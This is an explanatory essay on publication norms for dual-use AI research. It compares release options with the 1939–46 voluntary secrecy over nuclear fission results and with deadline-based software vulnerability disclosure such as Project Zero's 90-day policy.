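# Publication norms in AI research and what follows if the whole industry adopts them

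## What a publication norm is and what it can change

Publication norms in AI research are the expectations that researchers and companies share about what to publish, when, and in how much detail, whether or not a law enforces them. Researchers have long favoured openness, expecting to read one another's papers and often to run one another's code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the companies that build the most capable models now disclose less than they did, while models that anyone can download have become more competitive than ever. The hard decisions concern dual-use-relevant work, which is research whose results help both beneficial and harmful uses. This includes safety research that also makes AI systems more capable.

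Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes models easier to correct, meaning that they comply more often when a person tells them to stop or change course. The method also makes them better at difficult tasks, because training improves a model more when it responds well to correction. If the lab publishes the method, other developers can make their own models easier to correct, and outsiders can check whether it works as well as the lab believes. But publishing also gives every developer the capability gain, including incautious ones with weaker safeguards than the lab's. If the lab doesn't publish, it keeps its lead time over the next developer, which it may or may not use for safety work.

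When a method makes models both more capable and more correctable, the effect of publishing it depends largely on whether others can copy the capability gain alone. If a single step produces both effects, anyone who copies the method also gets the safety benefit, but if they can leave out the part that makes models correctable, publication may mostly spread capability.

### Norms, company policies and laws

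A company policy applies only to that company, and its managers can change it when they like. Google DeepMind, for example, introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) tentatively links this change to researchers leaving.

A law binds everyone under it, and a state enforces it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives two American precedents for legal limits on publication. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon designs by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. The paper proposes a similar rule for AI, under which high-risk organisations would submit results to a reviewing authority before publishing. Laws can also restrict more than their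 drafters intended. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their export-control list, and critics cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) say this hinders routine work such as sharing information about software flaws across borders. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) raises the related concern that ordinary scientific publication can bring research under the Act despite its exemptions.

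A norm doesn't need an employer or a law to enforce it. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people conform because they believe that others conform and that others approve of conforming. Openness in AI has worked this way. No employer or statute required it, but researchers protested when a publisher launched *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a closed-access journal. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) treats the backlash as evidence of how strong the expectation was. Because norms depend on what people believe about each other, they are hard to change deliberately. Nobody can amend a norm the way a parliament amends a law, and a norm can disappear quite suddenly once people stop expecting it of each other.

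Stated principles are weak evidence that a norm exists. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Researchers acknowledged in 57% of these papers that their work had dual uses, but they reported countermeasures in only 15%.

Several groups influence publication norms in AI. Conferences set conditions for acceptance. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked researchers for a "broader impact statement" in 2020 and introduced a checklist covering ethics and reproducibility in 2021. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that conferences and journals go further and review papers separately for risk. Funders can attach terms to grants. Governments can pressure labs without passing laws. For example, the US National Security Agency reportedly asked companies to pause research into breaking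 encryption, though the agency disputes this, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

The labs probably have the most influence over what gets published, because they own the results and can skip peer review by posting on their own websites. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may make public about them, citing the risk to trade secrets. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) attributes the difficulty of agreeing on a single standard to the field's fragmentation. The institute also considered the objection that strict rules could create a "black market" for research.

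### What a lab can release separately

"Publishing" covers several things that a lab can release one at a time. For the lab with the new training method, they look roughly like this:

| What the lab releases | What a copier gains | What the copier still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it is possible | A reason to look: easier correction and higher capability can go together | Any idea of how |
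| The idea | The right direction to search in | The details, and the list of things that failed |
| The full method | A recipe that a strong team can rebuild | Working code, data and computing power |
| The code | A head start, mostly for a weaker team | Data and computing power |
| The data | The examples of correction that the lab collected | The training procedure, if the lab kept it back |
| The weights, a model's learned numerical parameters | A finished model to run or modify, with no bill for the original training | The know-how to build the next one |
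| Use of the model through the lab's own service | The model's answers, which can help to train an imitation | Control: the lab can monitor use and cut it off |

How much each row helps depends on who is copying, so the rows don't form a strict order from least to most helpful. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Each layer has its own zone. A strong insight helps an expert team that had almost found it. Code helps a less skilled team more, because the experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training. A lab should therefore guard the idea if it worries about a well-funded rival, and the weights if it worries about amateurs. Open weights, which anyone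 can download and run, also let users remove the safeguards. In the example, those might include the correctability itself.

Whether AI research appears in a journal or a blog post matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or weights to verify the work and build on it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, makes this point in an article excerpted on the blog Roughly Daily.

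Researchers already publish some parts of their work and withhold others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. It includes the measurements but withholds the templates for generating such posts, on the grounds that a market for this manipulation already exists and that defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do. For alignment research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a tier in which a lab announces a result and its rationale now and releases the materials later. The tier is modeled on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep the synthesis route secret. In the same way, a lab with the training method would publish the tests of correctability and withhold the training procedure. Outsiders could then examine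 the evidence but not reproduce the result, and they would still learn that such a method exists.

### Release options and defaults

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the publication decision into content, timing and distribution. Content covers which of the layers above a lab releases and how much of each. A lab can release a smaller model, part of the data, or a paper with less detail. Their companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), lists options for timing and distribution.

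On timing, the lab could publish at once, on a fixed later date, or after an event such as another group publishing the same thing. It could also withhold the method and reconsider every two months, or release stronger versions in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. On distribution, it could share the work with everyone, with applicants it approves one at a time, with organisations that pass an audit to a given "safety level", or with a trusted circle of research groups.

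Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed time. Structured access means letting outsiders use a model or dataset under certain conditions without giving them a copy.

A publication norm sets what labs do with their research by default. Under release by default, labs publish unless they have a specific reason to withhold, while withholding by default requires a specific reason to publish. Graduated release is anything in between, including staged, delayed, redacted or access-controlled publication.

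The default matters because whoever wants to depart from it has to make the case, which is often hard to do for a single paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", where two harmless-looking results combine into a dangerous one, and a "slow drip problem", where research advances so gradually that no step looks like the one to stop at. Work of this kind gets published when release is the default, but making withholding the default would also hold back a lot of harmless and useful work, because nobody has a specific reason to push for its release.

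Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, also argue for caution, because a lab can later publish what it withholds today but cannot take back what it has published. However, publishing later cannot always undo the effects of withholding. If developers spend a year training models that resist correction because a lab withheld a better method, publishing that method afterwards does not make up for the lost time.

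### Five questions for comparing cases

Earlier AI releases and disclosure rules in other fields differ in so many ways that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. These are who would have found the result anyway and when, who used it, what rivals did, whether defenders or attackers gained more, and whether people kept following the norm.

Independent discovery, another group reaching the same result without the publication, limits how much any release can change. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives this a simple form. Suppose that an actor shut out of a model finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. By time *t* the actor has a substitute anyway with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the model today therefore adds only

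q · e^(−λt)

to the capability the actor can expect to have at time *t*, where *q* is what the model is worth to that actor. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, imitate or buy their way to a substitute, and 0.70 for scattered defenders. After one year, a release has then added about 39% of *q* for the adversaries and about 50% for the defenders. An opportunist with no other route gets nearly all of it. These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best release policy depends heavily on the range of values one allows. Still, the formula makes it clear that "they would have got it anyway" is a claim about particular people and particular dates.

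People who can read a result don't necessarily use it. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a progression from awareness of a capability, to turning it into a usable tool, to sustained use that benefits the user. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote, but nobody had made it into an easy-to-use product. Diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond the group that first had it, can stall at any of these stages.

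Rivals can copy the result, publish more of their own work in return, or use the result without publishing anything. For the training method, it would also be useful to know which half they adopted.

Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast a software flaw, which a vendor can often patch automatically on every machine, with a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud worked because people trust a familiar voice, which no software patch can change. They tentatively conclude that publication does less for security in AI than in computer security. They considered only misuse, leaving out the wider benefits of open science.

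Whether a publication norm lasts depends on what happens after someone first breaks it. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "defector problem," in which a group that ignores an agreement to hold back may gain a competitive edge, and the others notice.

### One lab's choice and an industry-wide rule

The effect of one lab's decision to withhold a method is a poor guide to the effect of a rule that all labs follow. Suppose four rivals of the lab in the example are working on the same problem, each has a 30% chance of finding the method within a year, and all four publish what they find. If the lab withholds, there is only a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that the method stays unpublished for the year. The lab can reasonably conclude that withholding achieves little. But each of the other four can reason the same way, and the method is then published because every lab assumed it would be. If all five withhold,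 the rivals may still find the method, but it won't reach the public through a paper.

This is why Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

A rule also changes what each lab expects from the others, and so how it behaves before it has anything to publish. A lab that publishes alone gives away its lead and gets nothing in return, but under a general norm of release it also receives its rivals' results, which may save it much duplicated work. It may also invest less in research whose benefits it cannot keep, or shift its effort to areas the norm does not cover, such as data and computing power. If everyone publishes, leads shrink, and Wasil and colleagues expect closer competitors to feel more pressure to cut back on safety. Researchers have examined this claim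 in detail using formal models of technology races. Wasil and colleagues also point out that indiscriminate sharing favours the least careful developers, so caution at nine labs in ten may not help much.

When labs withhold research by default, outsiders can't easily tell whether the secrecy protects the public or the lab's revenue. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that a lab could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

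The answer to the field-wide question may be poor advice for a single lab, because a lab that follows the best rule alone may make the sacrifice without producing the benefit. If a lab that wants everyone to withhold does so while its four rivals publish, it gives up credit for the discovery in return for, on the figures above, a one-in-four chance of a year's delay.

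## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946: a voluntary agreement not to publish

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Physicists soon asked whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. If each fission released enough neutrons to cause at least one more, the result would be a self-sustaining chain reaction, which might drive a power station or, possibly, a bomb. Whether this could happen depended largely on the average number of neutrons released per fission, which nobody had yet measured.

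Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs Szilard's response from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935, before anyone knew of fission, Szilard suggested that physicists working in this dangerous area show their results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

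### Szilard's proposal and the French refusal

Szilard tried again in January 1939 at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard says in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he thought it was to assume a chain reaction would work and take precautions.

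On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission research in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals. He asked for no commitment and wrote mostly to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

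The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for secrecy, and Fermi agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the French hadn't given the number of neutrons per fission, and that if Columbia kept withholding its papers, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. This would have worked only if Joliot wanted their results more than he wanted to publish his own.

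By 31 March Szilard's circle had a definite plan, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that secrecy could work.

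The French cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, and then that Joliot's opinion was "to publish now". An American news service had already reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that these were delayed neutrons, which he considered harmless, but a second news release had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. It seemed to the French that the secret was leaking and someone else was getting the credit. They needed that credit to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

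Joliot disliked secrecy, but on 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. The US government's own history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who had papers from both sides, gives the fuller and more convincing account. He also finds that the French misjudged the competition, believing that physicists everywhere were working on fission neutrons when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

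Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan. George Pegram, the senior physicist whom the Columbia group had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers. If the other laboratories had stayed silent, they would have given up credit while the French kept publishing what Germany needed to know.

### What governments did after the French paper

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, so the French overestimate probably made one seem more likely than the correct figure would have.

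In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. By October a German army project was gathering speed at several universities, according to *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Literary Hub's extract from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Foreign publications certainly influenced some of them. The *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, cited recent research papers, "most of them published abroad", in proposing military work on uranium.

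The pact probably could not have kept the neutron result secret for long. A chronology from the American Institute of Physics shows that groups in Washington, Paris and Berkeley started fission research within days of each other in January 1939. The *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* records that Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov made their own measurement in the Soviet Union and published it in 1940. So a successful pact might have kept the result from Soviet physicists for about a year, and from German ones for perhaps less.

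It isn't clear that Germany gained more from the paper than its enemies did. The German project started early but never came close to building a bomb. The British work that Thomson began led to optimistic reports in 1941, which helped persuade the US government to expand its own programme, as Smyth describes. Szilard had wanted to keep the result from Germany, but publishing it also alerted the countries he hoped would build a bomb first.

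### How the norm took hold in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly continued. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help, but as late as April 1940 he had received only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. A letter from Albert Einstein, reproduced in *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012), warned that Szilard's papers would appear "unless they are held up". Since Szilard had asked the journal to wait, the warning may have been meant to press officials to act. Szilard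 also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a lot to ask of someone without a reputation, and suggested that the government pay young physicists extra for not publishing.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton showed Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that neutrons could split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay publication. But Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley had not connected their own work with fission, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed their letter on making neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had predicted.

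This is close to Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem. Secrecy can make the problem worse, because researchers who haven't seen a sensitive paper can't know which of their own findings would complete it.

Protests against the neptunium letter, some from as far away as Britain, helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had proposed a screening committee at the National Research Council. He recalled in an interview (*Gregory Breit*, Weart, 1975) that some colleagues were sceptical, and that he described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Journal editors sent the committee any paper they had doubts about. Breit usually circulated the paper to the members, most of them physicists, and told the editor whether to print it. No law required anyone to take part. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told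 Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on fission.

Breit also told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The *Physical Review* received the first report of plutonium, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* by Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, in January 1941. It printed the paper in 1946 with a note giving the date of receipt and explaining the voluntary delay. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. The system removed one of the French objections, because a laboratory could delay publication without risking its claim to a discovery. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar system in which AI labs would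 store findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

Smyth reports "complete cooperation" and says the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945, but his account makes it seem more severely tested than it was. War work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the committee then had almost no papers to screen.

### Did withheld graphite measurements mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that absorbs very few neutrons and slows the rest so that they cause more fissions. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then made the same request, and Fermi kept the result secret.

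In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrongly reported that carbon absorbs a substantial share of neutrons. The German project gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart says that publishing the American figure for carbon "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, a qualification that popular versions of the story tend to drop.

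The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, doubts that Bothe's faulty measurement decided Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. On his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities in the graphite could explain the absorption Bothe measured, and army officials still preferred heavy water because they thought purifying enough graphite would cost too much. If so, the American paper would have confirmed something the Germans already had reason to suspect. The French had also chosen heavy water, the British followed them, and Soviet physicists did not at first take carbon seriously. The preference for heavy water therefore didn't depend on Bothe's mistake, although Weart takes the same facts to mean that the American figure could have redirected all these programmes.

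Soviet experience also suggests that knowing about graphite would not have helped Germany much by itself. During the war the Soviet project lacked the uranium for a graphite reactor, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995). It got one running only in December 1946, after finding uranium in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Withholding the measurement probably did the Allies little harm and may have denied Germany a useful shortcut, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevented a German bomb.

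### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

Flerov, who had measured the neutrons from fission before the war, was serving in the Soviet air force when he looked for new papers on uranium in the American journals and found none. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

The influence of Flerov's letter is much less certain than the inference he drew in it. Soviet intelligence had a text from the Maud Committee, the British group that judged a bomb feasible, by October 1941, according to *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flerov had worked. The same history says the fate of his original letters is still unclear. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one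 addressed to him. However, the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, remembered the letters as an essential factor. Stalin approved new uranium work in September 1942, but serious work began only in the spring of 1943. The spies' reports probably mattered more, and Flerov may have helped by making the case to people who weren't allowed to see them.

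The silence was easy to notice because physicists had been publishing regularly on fission and then suddenly stopped. TIME even reported that American scientific bodies had announced the censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of material. To hide the gap, the Americans would have had to keep printing plausible but unimportant papers on uranium. Breit's committee did let through work it considered innocuous, but too little to keep Flerov from noticing the gap.

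He could infer from the missing papers that others thought a bomb worth pursuing, but not how to build one. That can still be enough to prompt a competitor to start work, and AI companies face the same difficulty when, for example, rumours spread about cryptographic results they haven't published.

### The Smyth Report and the end of the secrecy

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed that an atomic bomb worked. Days later the US government published the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the bomb. In *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) calls the report "one of the more improbable things to come out of World War II".

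Officials meant the report to mark the boundary between what could be discussed and what had to stay secret. It explained the basic physics and the project's organisation, and discussed plutonium in some detail. In the foreword, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face penalties under the Espionage Act. Scientists could now tell roughly what they were free to discuss, which they couldn't have done under a rule that everything was secret.

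Soviet scientists used the report to help choose among possible methods. It is hard to tell how much time it saved them, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists checked everything in his account because they weren't sure it was reliable. An official American publication may have been useful partly because it was easier to trust. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

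The Smyth Report also made it easier to release older work. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print 18 withheld letters and articles. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces his correspondence. Tate thought the letters contained nothing the report hadn't already indicated. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that waiting longer would do "actual harm" to research, but worried about the "spy scare hysteria." Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee, replied that neither authors nor editors had a legal duty to consult anyone, though it would be prudent to do so. Many of the papers appeared in April.

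### Differences from AI companies

The fission agreement needed far fewer people than an AI agreement would. One editor handled nearly all the important American physics papers, and in early 1939 only two groups were doing the crucial experiment. Even so, one refusal defeated the plan. Wasil and colleagues describe an AI field that has a handful of major labs and gains new research groups every few months. None of these labs or groups needs an editor to publish.

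The war also did much to persuade physicists to withhold results. Fermi and Lawrence accepted this in 1940, though they had opposed it or would have opposed it shortly before, and the people they wanted to keep results from were on the other side of a war. AI companies would have to agree with the competitors they most want to beat. If they waited for an emergency before agreeing, the important results might already be public.

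Materials and equipment were another obstacle to anyone who wanted to copy the physicists. A reader of Turner's paper would still have needed tonnes of uranium, a working reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. Training a leading AI model also takes large numbers of scarce, advanced chips, but someone who downloads a finished model does not have to train it.

Dated manuscripts were also a better substitute for publication in physics than they would be in business. Seaborg could wait five years to publish and still receive a Nobel Prize. Wasil and colleagues note that AI labs publish partly to attract investors and talented researchers, and a paper that will appear in five years does little to help a company that needs either this year.

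## Software vulnerabilities: disclosure with a deadline

Security researchers have kept up a norm for publishing software vulnerabilities for more than two decades, without the pressure of a war and with many competing companies involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its users don't want, such as hand over their data. The vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the program, can usually remove the flaw by releasing a correction called a patch. Users stay at risk until they install it, and anyone who reads about the flaw in the meantime may be able to use it against them.

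### How deadlines replaced private reports

A private report gives the vendor time to fix a flaw but little reason to hurry. For over a decade, the researchers who later formed Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, let vendors choose when a flaw became public. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed.

Other researchers published full details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where customers, attackers and the vendor all read them at the same time. This put pressure on vendors but left users exposed while the vendor wrote a patch. In 2000 Jeff Forristal, a security consultant then known as Rain Forest Puppy, drafted a compromise called RFPolicy. According to Dark Reading, researchers under the policy would let the vendor fix the flaw first, but could publish without its consent if it stopped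 giving updates or took unreasonably long.

Later that year the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group that had coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, replaced "unreasonably long" with a fixed deadline. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule. It allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC may also decline to publish a report. When the rule was new, Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, which are working examples of how to use a flaw.

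Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In 2015 it began allowing 14 more days if the vendor committed to releasing a patch in that time. In 2021 it adopted a "90+30" rule, under which it waited another 30 days to publish the technical details if the vendor released a patch within the first 90. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes the extra month as a cushion for businesses to install patches. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

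In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the affected vendor and product, and the date the deadline would expire, within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial that left out technical details. The team thinks the announcements tell attackers very little, because all complex software contains flaws. Flerov learned much more in 1942 from the existence of an American uranium project.

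### Project Zero's record

By 29 July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the vulnerabilities that Project Zero had reported with a 90-day deadline. Since the grace period began in February 2015, they have fixed 96.9%. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since then, vendors fixed about 85% within the original 90 days and another 238 during the grace period.

The team also extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors had good reason to believe that it would publish once a deadline passed. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors.

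These figures don't show how fast vendors would have been without a deadline. Project Zero offers some evidence on this. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But both might have improved anyway as companies took security more seriously.

Some of the speed may also have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other researchers reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline. If every researcher set a deadline, vendors couldn't speed up all their fixes by reprioritizing. They would have to hire more people or work more efficiently. Project Zero hopes for this, but we can't tell from one team's record whether it would happen.

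### Evidence on patches and attacks

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the effect of disclosure on a wider set of vendors. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure led them to patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also patched faster when a flaw was severe or CERT/CC had handled it. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

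*An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior*, the journal version published in 2010, reports that disclosure makes the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times as high. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing its patch on a given day, disclosure would raise that to about 2.4%. The figure describes how quickly vendors release patches, so it doesn't mean that they eventually patch 2.4 times as many flaws.

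Nobody assigned flaws at random to public or private disclosure, so the estimate depends on the statistical model. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the same 2001–2003 dataset went unpatched. The raw curves conflict with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible explanation is that researchers kept the worst flaws private and vendors fixed those first, which would make private reporting look more effective than it was. The speed-up is plausible, and Project Zero's experience is consistent with it, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure of 29 days.

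Faster patches don't necessarily reduce attacks, because attackers read disclosures too and users don't install patches at once. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later analysis of exploit code that covered 15 months. Attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. The timing of exploit code could shift the balance either way.

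Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one part of what a real attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. The team says it has seen no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it published before a patch and flaws it published after one. But the team is judging its own policy, and its argument depends on few people having the skill to turn a report into an attack.

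### An example with three policies

Exposure here means the time during which attackers know about a flaw and users haven't installed the patch. In this example, a researcher finds a flaw on day 0 and can publish it immediately, set a 90-day deadline, or tell only the vendor and set no date, which the table calls silence. The vendor takes 20 days to release a patch if the flaw is public, 80 days under the deadline and 300 days under silence. Users install the patch 20 days after its release.

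Attackers learn of the flaw from the researcher's publication, from their own work or from the patch itself, whichever comes first. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Patch released | Users protected | Exposure if attackers would find the flaw on day 400 | Exposure if attackers find it on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Day 20 | Day 40 | 40 days | 40 days |
| 90-day deadline | Day 80 | Day 100 | 20 days | 90 days |
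| Silence | Day 300 | Day 320 | 20 days | 310 days |

If attackers would have found the flaw late, silence does as well as the deadline, and immediate publication is the worst choice. If they find it early, immediate publication is the best and silence is terrible. The researcher usually doesn't know which situation applies. Let *p* be the probability that attackers find the flaw on day 10 rather than day 400. Expected exposure under the deadline is then

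90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p* days,

which is less than 40 days as long as *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. A deadline is therefore a sensible compromise when early discovery is possible but fairly unlikely, and it gets worse as rediscovery becomes more common.

Counting days of exposure makes immediate publication look somewhat better than it is. An attacker who finds a flaw independently may keep it secret and use it against a few targets, while publication tells every attacker about it at once.

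### Why software is a favourable case

The example depends on when attackers would have found the flaw, how soon a patch exists and how quickly users install it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about research in general. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers, and whether attackers could apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise.

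For defenders, they ask whether the publication contains anything new, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and what it would cost to spread. They also consider whether knowledge of an attack helps with defence. Knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge, for instance, does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Software does well on most of these criteria. A patch spreads automatically, often takes only weeks to write, and removes the flaw completely. Publishing a software flaw also helps attackers less, because they are fairly likely to find it themselves. Finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

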